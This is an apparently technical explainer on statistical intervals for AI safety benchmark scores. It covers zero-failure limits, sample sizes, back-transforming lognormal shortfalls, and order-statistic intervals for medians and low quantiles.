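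However, the evaluator has to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided interval before seeing the scores. Suppose an evaluator reports the one-sided exact limit after a perfect score and the two-sided exact interval otherwise. With 100 prompts and a true failure rate of 2.96%, the reported range contains the true rate in about 94% of tests. Always using the two-sided exact interval would keep that figure at 95% or higher.

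A report needs to state the interval method as well as the confidence level. Tuyl and colleagues found that no other popular frequentist method leads to the rule of three. The one-sided 95% limit is about $2.7/n$ with the Wilson method and about $1.9/n$ with the Jeffreys method.

Upper limits can also mislead when used in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several rule-of-three limits gives an even more pessimistic result. If a model passes 100 prompts in each of ten harm categories, each category's limit is 2.95%, and so is the average of the ten limits. But the 1,000 passes together support a limit of 0.30% on the average failure rate across the categories.

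Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe a case where a supposedly cautious limit on the false-positive rate made an illness look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three for the false-positive rate gave roughly a 2% probability that she had the disorder, while the researchers' own, lower estimate of the rate gave about 5%. They argue for reporting the whole posterior distribution instead of a single worst case.

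A one-sided exact limit, chosen in advance, still seems the best default for a simple claim about how rarely a model fails. Readers can check it with a calculator, and it does not depend on a prior.

### Choosing a prior

A uniform or Jeffreys prior puts half of its probability on failure rates above 50%. Winkler and colleagues call such assumptions inappropriate when events are rare, and this one is plainly wrong for most recent models on a safety benchmark. The exact limit is no more realistic when interpreted as a Bayesian limit. *Using Auxiliary Information to Improve Wildlife Disease Surveillance* points out that, for surveys that find no infected animals, the exact limit corresponds to a prior belief that every animal is infected.

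Lyles, Weiss and Waller (2020), in *Calibrated Bayesian Credible Intervals for Binomial Proportions*, choose the prior to give the interval good coverage rather than to represent realistic beliefs about the rate. They calculate the lower limit from a Beta($\kappa$, $1-\kappa$) prior and the upper limit from a Beta($1-\kappa$, $\kappa$) prior. Setting $\kappa=1/2$ gives the Jeffreys interval, and $\kappa=0$ gives the exact interval. With 100 passes and no failures, $\kappa=1/4$ gives an upper limit of 3.1% on the failure rate, between the Jeffreys limit of 2.5% and the exact limit of 3.6%.

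To choose $\kappa$, they divide the range of true rates into regions and require the average miss rate on each side to be at most 2.5% in every region. Narrower regions bring the resulting interval closer to the exact one. This is a sensible compromise for a safety test, as long as one of the regions is a narrow band near the ceiling.

An informative prior uses what the evaluator already knows, such as the failure rate of an earlier model. In a medical example from Winkler and colleagues, an old contrast agent for X-rays causes serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the new agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues choose a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% probability that the risk is below 0.75%, which lowers the limit to 0.11%. When they keep the mean and vary the prior's weight from the equivalent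 of 1 patient to 5,000, the limit never exceeds 0.4%.

The argument for this is that ignoring the old agent discards most of the relevant evidence. But the fitted prior, Beta(0.042, 27.96), implies more than the two judgements used to fit it. It also gives an even chance that the risk is below about one in 700 million, which few doctors would claim about a new drug.

A prior based on an earlier model's results raises a similar difficulty, because it assumes the new model fails about as often as the old one, which the safety test is supposed to check. Suppose the old model failed 2 of 1,000 prompts and an evaluator uses a Beta(2, 998) prior for its successor. The upper end of the central 95% range is 0.56% before any testing and 0.51% after the new model passes 100 prompts, so the low limit comes almost entirely from the old model's results. A new model with a true failure rate of 2% would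 have a 13% chance of passing all 100 prompts and receiving the same 0.51% limit.

In his reply to the letters, Winkler advised analysts to commit to a prior but show how other reasonable priors would change the result. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability, takes this further by finding the least favourable result among all priors that agree with the few beliefs the assessor states (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022). Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives such worst cases for the probability that safety-critical software will keep running without failure.

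For example, suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that a model's failure rate is at most 0.1% and will say nothing more. The least favourable prior puts that 90% at exactly 0.1% and the other 10% just above the rate in question, here 1%. After 100 passes, the probability that the failure rate is at most 1% is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.999^{100}}{0.9\times0.999^{100}+0.1\times0.99^{100}}=95.7\%.$$

The evaluator was already 90% confident before the perfect score, which raised that confidence to 95.7%.

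### How many prompts does a claim need?

Solving $(1-q)^n\le0.05$ for $n$ gives the number of prompts a model must pass, with no failures, to support the claim that its failure rate is at most $q$ at one-sided 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists the same figures for zero failures. The other columns use the exact limit for one or two failures.

| Claimed failure rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
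|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

A two-sided 95% interval needs more prompts even with no failures: 368, 3,688 and 36,887.

One failure raises the required number of prompts by 58%, from 299 to 473. An evaluator who planned 299 prompts and sees one failure has an upper limit of 1.6% on the failure rate. They can't just add 174 more prompts, because that makes the test easier to pass. A model with a true failure rate of 1% passes the original test 5.0% of the time, but 7.6% of the time if the evaluator can extend the test after one failure. Anyone who wants to keep adding prompts needs a method designed for repeated looks at the data.

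Good models often fail these tests too. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 prompts without a failure. For a 95% chance, its failure rate would have to be about 0.017%, which is 58 times lower than the 1% upper bound given by a perfect score.

Kaur compared eight evaluation suites with these requirements. Seven have at least 299 prompts, but even the largest, with 2,100, is too small to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would have a 59% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. The exact upper limit on the failure rate after such a score is 0.57%.

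Kaur also measures how far a perfect score should shift belief between two specific failure rates. On 520 prompts, a perfect score favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. With a single failure, the result still favours 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 7.

All of these numbers assume independent prompts and would be higher if the prompts were related. Kaur argues that when an expert tries a hundred attacks on a model, adapting each one to the last reply, this counts as one trial, not a hundred. Such a campaign can still be strong evidence if it usually succeeds against unsafe models and rarely against safe ones. For the rarest harms, it may be the only practical kind of evidence, because claiming a failure rate below 0.001% would take 299,572 independent prompts with no failures.

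## How can the mean of graded scores be recovered after a transform?

Averaging the logs of the shortfalls and converting back gives their geometric mean. Recovering the arithmetic mean requires a correction for how much the logs vary. The correction can come from an assumed distribution, usually the lognormal, or from the observed spread of the data. Perfect scores need separate treatment because their shortfall is zero, which has no log.

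### Cox's interval for lognormal shortfalls

When the logs of the shortfalls follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean shortfall is $e^{m+\sigma^2/2}$. The evaluator can estimate the exponent from the sample mean $\bar y$ and sample variance $s^2$ of the logs. The statistician David Cox suggested this 95% interval for it:

$$\bar y+\frac{s^2}{2}\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n}+\frac{s^4}{2(n-1)}} .$$

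The term $s^2/n$ under the square root is the estimated variance of the average log. The other term is the estimated variance of $s^2/2$. The sample variance of $n$ normal observations has a variance of $2\sigma^4/(n-1)$, and halving the sample variance divides this by four. The two terms add because the mean and variance of a normal sample are independent. Exponentiating the endpoints gives an interval for the mean shortfall.

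Take the earlier example of 200 lognormal shortfalls with a median of 0.02 and a log standard deviation of 1.2:

- The centre is $\ln 0.02+0.72=-3.192$, which converts to 0.041, the true mean shortfall.
- The standard error is $\sqrt{0.0072+0.0052}=0.111$, so the interval extends 0.218 on each side.
- The ends, −3.410 and −2.974, convert to shortfalls of 0.033 and 0.051, or scores of 0.949 to 0.967.

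The transform-first interval for the same data was 0.976 to 0.983. It left out the 0.72 and the error in estimating it, which contributes 42% of the variance here.

Olsson proposed replacing 1.96 with the corresponding value from Student's t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, which is larger in small samples. With 200 replies the multiplier is 1.97 and the interval barely changes. With 20 replies it is 2.09, and the interval for the mean score widens from 0.917–0.980 to 0.913–0.980.

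Olsson's simulation used a log standard deviation of 1 (a skewness of 6.2) and 1,000 samples of each size. The nominal 95% intervals performed as follows. "Too low" means the whole interval lay below the true mean, which for shortfalls makes the model look safer than it is.

| Sample size | Cox coverage | Olsson coverage | Olsson too low | Olsson too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.2% | 93.5% | 5.9% | 0.6% |
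| 10 | 91.1% | 93.9% | 5.9% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 94.2% | 95.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 95.4% | 95.5% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 94.4% | 94.4% | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Olsson also tried log standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, which correspond to skewnesses of 1.8 and 414. All the methods did somewhat worse as the spread increased, but their ranking stayed the same.

An earlier comparison by Zhou and Gao (1997) was less favourable to Cox's interval. *Inferences on the means of lognormal distributions using generalized p-values* (Krishnamoorthy and Mathew, 2003) reports that Zhou and Gao found Cox's method satisfactory only in large samples, and that simple methods covered the mean too often or too rarely in smaller ones. Olsson thinks using 1.96 instead of the t value may explain the poor results in small samples.

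The t value does not fix the imbalance between the two sides, which has the same cause as in the standard interval. Maiklad (2008) simulated 5,000 samples for each of 49 combinations of sample size and log variance. With 10 observations and a log variance of 2 or more, every time Olsson's interval missed the mean, it was too low. With 200 observations and a log variance of 1, it was too low in about 70% of the misses.

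### Land's exact method

Charles Land, who published Cox's suggestion in 1971, also found an interval with exactly the nominal coverage for lognormal data of any sample size. Write $\eta$ for the log of the true mean. For each candidate value of $\eta$, Land's method calculates

$$T=\frac{\sqrt n\,(\bar y-\eta)}{s},\qquad V^2=\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i-\eta)^2 .$$

The distribution of $T$ depends on the unknown $\sigma$. But for a fixed $\eta$, $V$ contains all the information the data provide about $\sigma$, so the distribution of $T$ among samples with the same $V$ does not depend on $\sigma$. The interval contains every $\eta$ for which the observed $T$ is not too extreme in that conditional distribution.

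Environmental agencies use this method in the form of an upper limit, $\exp(\bar y+s^2/2+sH/\sqrt{n-1})$, where $H$ comes from tables indexed by $n$, $s$ and the confidence level. Krishnamoorthy and Mathew wanted to avoid the tables, which cover only certain values of $s$. Their "generalized" interval takes the observed $\bar y$ and $s$ and repeatedly calculates

$$\bar y-\frac{Z}{\sqrt W}\cdot\frac{s}{\sqrt n}+\frac{s^2}{2W},$$

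where $Z$ is a random normal number and $W$ is a random chi-square number with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, divided by $n-1$. The middle 95% of the results is the interval for $\eta$. In their simulations with 5 to 25 observations and log variances from 0.5 to 100, it covered the true value between 94.6% and 95.2% of the time. Its upper limits nearly matched Land's except in the smallest samples.

The exact limits can be very high. With 11 observations and a log standard deviation of 1, Land's one-sided 95% upper limit is 2.6 times the estimated mean, compared with 1.9 times for Cox's method. With three observations and a log standard deviation of 0.5, Land's limit is almost ten times the estimate. Olsson's example uses nine carbon monoxide readings taken near an oil refinery. Eight are between 4 and 25, and one is 170. Their mean is 33.5. The upper end of the 95% interval is 73 for the standard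 method, 79 for Olsson's and 153 for the generalized interval.

The EPA recommended Land's limit for contaminated sites in 1992. In 1997 it published *The Lognormal Distribution in Environmental Applications* (Singh, Singh and Engelhardt, 1997), which called the limits unacceptably high for samples of 30 or fewer when the standard deviation of the data exceeds the mean. For lognormal data, that happens when the log standard deviation is above 0.83. The limits are high because a small lognormal sample contains little information about the far tail, not because of a mathematical error. But they depend on the data being lognormal even in that tail.

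### Duan's smearing estimate

Duan (1983) proposed a correction that needs no particular distribution. Suppose an evaluator has fitted a model on a transformed scale $g$. It predicts a value $\hat\theta$ for some kind of prompt, and the residuals $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are the differences between the transformed scores and their predictions. The smearing estimate adds every residual to $\hat\theta$, converts each sum back and averages the results:

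$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g^{-1}(\hat\theta+r_i).$$

With a log transform, the recovered mean is $e^{\hat\theta}$ times the average of $e^{r_i}$. For the two shortfalls used earlier, 0.01 and 0.25, the geometric mean is 0.05 and the exponentiated residuals are 0.2 and 5. Their average is 2.6, and $0.05\times2.6=0.13$, which is the arithmetic mean of the shortfalls.

When the statistical model is a single average, $\hat\theta+r_i$ is the transformed score of reply $i$, and converting it back returns the original score. Smearing therefore gives the plain sample mean for any transform, so an evaluator who wants one benchmark average gains nothing by taking logs and smearing.

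Smearing becomes useful when scores depend on harm category, prompt length or another variable. The evaluator can use residuals from all the prompts to convert the prediction for one category back to the original scale. Duan proved that the estimate converges to the true mean under mild conditions and called it a "low-premium insurance policy" against assuming the wrong distribution. In an example on medical spending, smearing could outperform estimates that assumed a distribution, even when the assumption was nearly true.

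The method does assume that the residuals have the same distribution for all prompts. Suppose two equally large categories have lognormal shortfalls with log standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.2. The correct factors are 1.20 and 2.05, but pooling the residuals gives 1.63 for both, so the estimated mean shortfall is 36% too high in the first category and 21% too low in the second, where serious failures are more common.

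A contributor to Statalist (2002), a forum for users of the statistics program Stata, noted that smearing is simple for logs but typically messy for other transforms. With a logit, for instance, no single factor works for all predictions, so the evaluator has to repeat the averaging for each one. Smearing also gives only a point estimate, so an interval requires a separate calculation of the estimate's error, for example by refitting the model to resampled replies.

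### Bias-corrected back-transforms

Hirose and colleagues correct the small bias that the curve of the transform leaves in average-first intervals. They convert the ends of the interval back and then shift and rescale them:

$$\frac{g^{-1}(\text{end})-Db/2}{1+aD/2}.$$

Here $D$ is the variance of the transformed average, and the constants $a$ and $b$ come from the transform. This linear correction works if the variance of a score is at most a quadratic function of its mean and $g$ is the matching variance-stabilising transform. Pass/fail scores meet the variance condition. For $n$ equally weighted scores and an arcsine transform, the correction turns a back-transformed rate $p$ into $(np+1/4)/(n+1/2)$, which is the same as adding a quarter of a pass and a quarter of a failure.

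Lognormal shortfalls also meet this condition if the evaluator knows their log standard deviation. In the example with 200 replies, the correction raises both ends of the average-first log interval by 0.8%, and with 20 replies it raises them by about 9%. The correction is far too small to repair a transform-first interval.

The simulations by Hirose and colleagues used pass/fail data from 15 or 50 survey areas. With 10 people per area, the corrected arcsine interval covered the true rate 93% of the time and the standard interval 89%. With 100 people per area, coverage was between 94% and 95% for both. Almost all the true rates were between 0.4 and 0.6, so these results provide no evidence about scores near the ceiling. Graded scores present another obstacle because their variance depends on how the judge distributes partial marks and cannot be calculated from the mean alone.

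### Adding a constant to perfect scores

An evaluator can add a small constant to every shortfall so that the zeros have logs, but the result then depends on the constant, even after Cox's correction. The table below shows this for the invented graded set, in which seventeen of the twenty scores are perfect and the ordinary mean is 0.950. It uses Cox's estimate and Olsson's interval.

| Constant added | Estimated mean score | 95% interval |
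|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.962 | 0.920 to 0.993 |
| 0.01 | 0.977 | 0.939 to 0.994 |
| 0.001 | 0.984 | 0.909 to 0.998 |
| 0.0001 | 0.982 | 0.602 to 0.999 |
| 0.00001 | 0.959 | −4.67 to 1.000 |

Reducing the constant $c$ from 0.01 to 0.001 cuts the estimated shortfall by 30%, from 0.023 to 0.016. Reducing it further raises the estimate again, and the interval eventually becomes absurd. As $c$ shrinks, the average log falls in proportion to $\ln c$, but the variance of the logs grows with the square of $\ln c$, so the correction $s^2/2$ eventually outweighs the fall in the average. The data provide no basis for choosing one constant over another, and the logs are far from normally distributed whichever constant is used, because 85% of them have the same value.

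The logit has the same problem at a score of 1. Michael Smithson and Jay Verkuilen popularised a remedy in 2006 that squeezes all the scores slightly towards one half:

$$s'=\frac{s(n-1)+1/2}{n}.$$

This avoids an arbitrary choice of constant, but it makes the value of a perfect score depend on the size of the test. A perfect score becomes 0.975 with 20 prompts and 0.9975 with 200, so its logit rises from 3.7 to 6.0. Squeezing the graded set, averaging the logits and converting back gives 0.962. The same procedure gives 0.995 for a test ten times as large with the same proportions of each mark, although the ordinary mean is 0.950 in both cases.

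Squeezing the scores moves the graded set's mean to 0.928, but the evaluator can recover the original mean exactly by reversing the formula. Problems arise when a nonlinear function stretches the gap between 0.975 and 1.

### Two-part models

A two-part model avoids taking the log of zero by treating perfect scores separately. Let $\pi$ be the share of replies below the ceiling and $\nu$ the mean shortfall among those replies. The mean shortfall over all replies is then $\pi\nu$. With $k$ imperfect replies out of $n$, the estimate of $\pi$ is $k/n$, and the log of the product has a variance of approximately

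$$\frac{1-\hat\pi}{k}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\nu)}{\hat\nu^2}.$$

The errors add in this way because the number of imperfect replies does not affect whether their average shortfall comes out too high or too low.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 replies are perfect and the other 100 have lognormal shortfalls with a median of 0.1 and a log standard deviation of 0.8. The estimated mean shortfall is 0.138 for the imperfect replies and 0.0138 overall. On the log scale, the share of imperfect replies contributes 0.0090 to the variance, and their mean shortfall contributes 0.0085 by Cox's formula, so the standard error is 0.132. The 95% interval is 0.0106 to 0.0178 for the overall mean shortfall, or 0.982 to 0.989 for the mean score. Calculating separate intervals for $\pi$ and $\nu$ and multiplying their ends would be a mistake, because it would make the interval in this example 41% wider on the log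 scale.

Splitting the data has no statistical benefit on its own. If the evaluator estimates $\nu$ by the ordinary average of the imperfect replies, the product equals the ordinary mean shortfall and has almost the same standard error. Any gain in precision comes from assuming a distribution for the imperfect replies. Here the lognormal assumption makes the interval 1.4% narrower on the log scale than the ordinary average would. Readers can still use the split to see whether a model fails often but slightly or rarely but badly.

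A lognormal distribution with extra zeros, called a delta-lognormal, is a standard model for rainfall, where the zeros are dry days. *Measuring the dispersion of rainfall using Bayesian confidence intervals* cites a comparison by Fletcher of three intervals for the delta-lognormal mean. The classical interval, based on work by John Aitchison, tended to have too low an upper limit, which for shortfalls would again make the model look better than it is. A modified version of Cox's interval and a profile-likelihood interval both did well. The profile-likelihood interval includes every mean that fits the data nearly as well as the best one when the other parameters are refitted for each mean.

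The beta distribution is an alternative to the lognormal that cannot go outside 0 and 1. In a one-inflated beta model, a reply is perfect with probability $1-\pi$, and otherwise its score has a beta distribution with mean $\mu_b$. The mean score is

$$(1-\pi)+\pi\mu_b ,$$

and perfect scores need no squeezing. Scores of exactly 0 still do, unless the evaluator gives them a probability of their own.

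But judges usually give a few fixed marks, and the distribution of those marks may not resemble a beta distribution. The usual maximum-likelihood fit depends on the averages of $\ln s$ and $\ln(1-s)$, so the fitted mean can differ from the observed one. Suppose 90% of the imperfect replies score 0.9 and 10% score 0.1. Their mean is 0.82, but the best-fitting beta distribution has a mean of 0.76. If one reply in ten is imperfect, the model gives an overall score of 0.976 when the true mean is 0.982. A larger test would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

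### When the assumed shape is wrong in the far tail

The mean of a skewed distribution depends heavily on rare values. In the lognormal example with a log standard deviation of 1.2, the worst 1% of replies contribute 13% of the mean shortfall. A test with 200 prompts has about two such replies. Cox's and Land's methods effectively replace them with an extrapolation from the other 198.

Schmoyer, Beauchamp and colleagues (1996), in *Difficulties with the lognormal model in mean estimation and testing*, point out that estimating a mean from a lognormal model is fragile. If the logs have a t-distribution instead of a normal one, the mean on the original scale is infinite, yet a t-distribution with many degrees of freedom is almost indistinguishable from a normal distribution in any realistic sample. A shortfall cannot exceed 1, so its mean is always finite, but for the same reason a good fit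 in the middle of the data is weak evidence that the estimated mean is accurate.

Tests of fit offer little protection against wrongly assuming that data are lognormal. Schmoyer and colleagues simulated data from gamma and truncated normal distributions, and the Shapiro-Wilk test, a common check for normality, did not easily detect that the data were not lognormal. They concluded that if the lognormal assumption is "at all suspect", methods based on the ordinary mean may do better.

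Cox's method overstates the mean shortfall when the tail is lighter than the lognormal's. If the shortfalls are exponentially distributed, the estimate $\exp(\bar y+s^2/2)$ converges to 28% above the true mean. Olsson's interval then contains the true mean only about half the time with 200 replies, and almost never with 800. White, in *Estimation of Expected Values of Environmental Pollutants with Lognormal and Gamma Distributions*, recommends the ordinary mean partly because it is unbiased under both lognormal and gamma distributions.

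The opposite error, underestimating the mean shortfall, is more worrying for a safety test. Suppose 99% of replies have lognormal shortfalls with a median of 0.02 and a log standard deviation of 0.6, and the remaining 1% are complete failures with a shortfall of 1. The true mean shortfall is 0.034, but Cox's estimate converges on 0.027. With 1,000 replies, Cox's interval typically runs from 0.026 to 0.028 and almost never contains the true mean, while the standard interval contains it about 93% of the time.

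With 1,000 replies, an evaluator who plots the data would notice about ten complete failures and could estimate their rate separately. A sample of 100 replies has a 37% chance of containing none. In that case, every method gives a mean shortfall near 0.024, and no transform can correct for failures that are missing from the sample.

Mixtures can also make estimates far too pessimistic. Singh and colleagues generated ten values from a normal distribution with mean 100, representing clean soil, and five from one with mean 1,000, representing contamination. The fifteen values passed two tests for lognormality at the 5% level. The mean of the mixture is 400, and the sample mean is 403, with a standard interval of 174 to 633. A lognormal fit gives an estimated mean of 695, and Olsson's interval runs from 154 to 3,149, although the largest value is 1,230. Safety scores may well have this structure,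 with the model handling one group of prompts well and another poorly.

### Transforming the sample mean instead

The simplest alternative is an average-first interval, which uses the logit of the mean score. Knowing that the 200 shortfalls are lognormal allows the use of Cox's interval, which is only about 12% narrower on the log scale.

Knowing it also helps balance the misses. Combining the Edgeworth correction with the curvature of the log gives the approximate chance that an average-first log interval lies entirely below the true mean shortfall:

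$$0.025+\frac{0.0846\,\gamma-0.112\,\sigma_d/\mu_d}{\sqrt n}.$$

$\mu_d$, $\sigma_d$ and $\gamma$ are the mean, standard deviation and skewness of the shortfalls. The term with $\sigma_d/\mu_d$ is the improvement from the log, and the logit gives almost the same one near the ceiling. In Olsson's setting with 200 observations, the formula predicts that the interval will be too low 5.2% of the time, or 6.2% without the improvement. The second figure is close to the 6.5% that Olsson found for the standard interval. Olsson's own interval was too low only 2.6% of the time. Averaging first and then transforming therefore removes less than a third of the error due to skewness when the shortfalls are lognormal.

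For pass/fail scores near the ceiling, $\gamma$ and $\sigma_d/\mu_d$ are almost equal, so the transform overcorrects the skewness error by about a third. This is why logit intervals for pass rates tend to miss on the cautious side. Graded scores usually fall between these cases, depending on how often imperfect replies are complete failures.

The logit of the sample mean is still the better default for a safety benchmark. A 12% narrower interval is a small gain compared with the risk that the interval almost never contains the true mean, and an evaluator can seldom check the far tail well enough to rule that out. Averaging before taking the logit also means that perfect scores cause no problem as long as at least one reply is imperfect. For the graded set of twenty, the logit interval is 0.800 to 0.989, and computing it doesn't require choosing a constant.

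If every reply gets a perfect score, the evaluator can still use the exact limit for pass/fail scores. No shortfall exceeds 1, so the mean shortfall cannot exceed the share of replies below the ceiling. After 100 perfect scores, the one-sided 95% upper limit on that share is 2.95%, so the mean score is at least 0.970 at the same confidence level.

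## When does an interval for the median help?

Unlike a mean, a median can be back-transformed without correction. At least half of all scores are at or below the median $m$, and at least half are at or above it. An increasing function $g$ keeps scores in order, so $g(m)$ is the median of the transformed scores, and converting it back gives $m$. The same holds for every other quantile, which is why Igelmann and colleagues find no transformation bias in back-transformed quantiles.

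With an even number of scores, converting the median logit back to a score can give a slightly different result from the median score, because evaluators usually report the median as the average of the two middle values. If the middle scores are 0.90 and 0.98, their average is 0.940, but averaging their logits and converting back gives 0.955. An interval avoids this problem if its ends are observed scores.

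### The order-statistic interval

Suppose an evaluator sorts 30 independent scores from lowest to highest and reports the 10th and the 21st as the ends of an interval. The interval lies entirely above the median $m$ only if the 10th score is above $m$, which means that at most nine scores are at or below it. If the distribution is continuous, each score has a probability of one half of being at or below $m$, so the number of such scores behaves like the number of heads in 30 coin tosses:

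$$P(\text{at most 9 heads})=\sum_{i=0}^{9}\binom{30}{i}\frac{1}{2^{30}}=0.0214.$$

By the same argument, the interval lies entirely below $m$ with probability 0.0214. Its coverage is therefore 95.7% for any continuous distribution, however skewed, and it is equally likely to miss $m$ on either side.

In general, write $X_{(r)}$ for the $r$-th lowest of $n$ scores. The interval from $X_{(r)}$ to $X_{(s)}$ has coverage

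$$\sum_{i=r}^{s-1}\binom ni\frac{1}{2^n}.$$

*Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) uses the $k$-th lowest and $k$-th highest scores as the limits, where $k$ is the largest number for which the probability of fewer than $k$ heads in $n$ fair coin tosses is at most 2.5%. With 30 scores, $k=10$, so the limits are the 10th and 21st scores. Using the 11th and 20th instead would lower the coverage to 90.1%. For larger samples, the University of York's *Confidence interval for a median and other quantiles* gives the approximate ranks $n/2\pm1.96\sqrt{n/4}$, both rounded up. For 30 scores, these are also 10 and 21.

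The method needs at least six scores. With five, even the interval from the lowest to the highest covers the median only 93.75% of the time.

A transform cannot improve this interval. The 10th lowest logit is the logit of the 10th lowest score, so an evaluator who takes logits, finds the interval and converts it back gets the same two scores as before.

### Ties

Judges often use only a few marks, so many graded scores are equal. Early work on these intervals assumed a smooth distribution, and Scheffe and Tukey (1945), in *Non-Parametric Estimation. I. Validation of Order Statistics*, extended them to any distribution. If several scores can equal the median, the chance that a score is at or below it exceeds one half, and so does the chance that a score is at or above it. The interval is then less likely to lie entirely above or entirely below the median. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2024), in *Inference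 for Median and a Generalization of HulC*, prove that coverage is at least the nominal level for every distribution and sample size if the interval includes its endpoints.

The extra coverage can be large. Suppose 60% of a model's replies are perfect, so the median is 1. An interval from 30 scores cannot lie above 1, so it misses the median only if it lies entirely below 1. That requires at most nine of the 30 replies to be perfect. This happens in 0.09% of samples, so the coverage is 99.9%.

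Frydman and Simon (2007), in *Discrete Quantile Estimation*, suggest reporting a higher confidence level after seeing ties in the data. In their example of 500 sorted values, the 99% interval for the 30th percentile runs from the 125th value (19) to the 177th (21). The 119th and 185th values are also 19 and 21, so the same interval could be reported with 99.87% confidence. In their simulations, which treat confidence levels as betting odds, the higher level was more realistic. But it changes from sample to sample, so it is not the coverage of a method fixed in advance, and "at least 95%" is easier to defend in a safety report.

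Ties can also make the median unstable. If exactly half of all replies are perfect and the next mark down is 0.875, then 0.875 and the perfect mark are both medians. Frydman and Simon show that the sample median then does not converge as the sample grows, but equals each of the two marks about half the time.

Another common method builds the interval from the sample median and its standard error. Paul and Kuchibhotla point out that this method, like the classical bootstrap, has the right coverage only in large samples and only if the distribution has a positive density at the median. Rubric scores that take only a few values have no density, so the order-statistic interval is safer for them.

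### Is a back-transformed mean also a median?

A transform-first interval covers the median if the transformed scores are symmetric, but transforming scores does not always make them symmetric. Taking logs reduces skewness in some data and reverses it in others. If shortfalls follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05, their skewness is 2, but the skewness of their logs is −1.14 because very small shortfalls have very low logs. These low values pull down the average log, so the geometric mean shortfall is 0.028, 19% below the median of 0.035.

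With 200 replies that match the population, the two methods give these intervals for the median score, whose true value is 0.965:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Transform-first, log | 0.966 to 0.977 |
| Order-statistic (86th and 115th scores) | 0.958 to 0.972 |

The transform-first interval would contain the true median in roughly a third of such tests. With 800 replies, it would contain it in fewer than 1%, because the interval narrows around the wrong number.

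If the logs are normal, the transform-first interval is better because it is narrower. In large samples the order-statistic interval is about $\sqrt{\pi/2}=1.25$ times as wide, and an evaluator would need about 57% more replies to bring it down to the same width. But the transform-first interval can't be computed if even one score is perfect, whereas the order-statistic interval only requires that the scores can be ranked.

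### A median of 1

When more than half of a model's replies are perfect, the median is 1. With 30 scores, the interval starts at the 10th lowest score, so it shrinks to the single point 1 once 21 scores are perfect. With 100 scores, the interval runs from the 40th lowest score to the 61st, so 61 perfect scores are enough.

A zero-width interval is a mistake for the mean but sound for the median, because 21 perfect replies in 30 are good evidence that more than half of all replies are perfect. However, a model that helps fully with 40% of harmful requests can get the same interval. The interval is still correct, but it doesn't measure how often the other replies are harmful, or how harmful they are.

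Here are two invented sets of 30 scores:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Scores of 0.95 | 9 | 6 |
| Scores of 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| 95% interval for the median | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Mean | 0.985 | 0.890 |
| Mean of the three lowest scores | 0.95 | 0 |

One reply in ten from Model D is a complete failure, and neither the median nor its interval shows it.

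Published scores show a milder version of the same effect. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) scored each model in ten areas of harm. The mean was 73.2% and the median 82.2%, because scores as low as 8.7% pulled down the mean. The mean also hid weaknesses, since six models averaged more than 83% but none of them responded safely to more than half of the prompts about privacy and impersonation.

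### Lower quantiles

The same method works for the 5th percentile, the score that 5% of replies fall at or below. The coin only has to come up heads with probability $q=0.05$ instead of one half:

$$P\big(X_{(r)}\le \xi_q\le X_{(s)}\big)\;\ge\;\sum_{i=r}^{s-1}\binom ni q^i(1-q)^{n-i},$$

where $\xi_q$ is the quantile. With 200 scores, the 4th and 17th lowest give an interval for the 5th percentile with at least 96.7% coverage.

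An interval for the 5th percentile can separate models that the median ranks wrongly. In the earlier comparison of two models with lognormal shortfalls, Model A had the better median but produced many more seriously unsafe replies than Model B. The 5th percentile is 0.856 for A and 0.933 for B. Typical intervals from 200 replies would be 0.764 to 0.896 for A and 0.914 to 0.943 for B, which do not overlap.

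The further a quantile lies in the tail, the more items it takes. If the lowest score is to serve as a one-sided 95% lower limit for the 5th percentile, the probability that every score lies above that percentile has to be at most 5%:

$$0.95^n\le0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge59.$$

This is Wilks' formula. The documentation of OpenTURNS, a software library for uncertainty analysis, lists the mirror-image result for the highest of 59 values and the 95th percentile. With 93 items, an evaluator can use the second-lowest score instead, which helps because a single judging error can determine the lowest score. A two-sided 95% interval needs at least 72 items, and with 72 it runs from the lowest score to the ninth-lowest.

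The one-sided limit requires 299 items for the 1st percentile and 2,995 for the 0.1th. These match the earlier figures for perfect pass/fail scores because the calculation is the same, with a score below the quantile treated as a failure.

Engineers use limits of this kind in product safety and call them tolerance bounds. The National Academies' *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012) describes how to find one from ordered test results and cautions that a small sample may not provide one. With 58 graded replies, the only lower limit the method can guarantee for the 5th percentile at 95% confidence is 0, the bottom of the scale.

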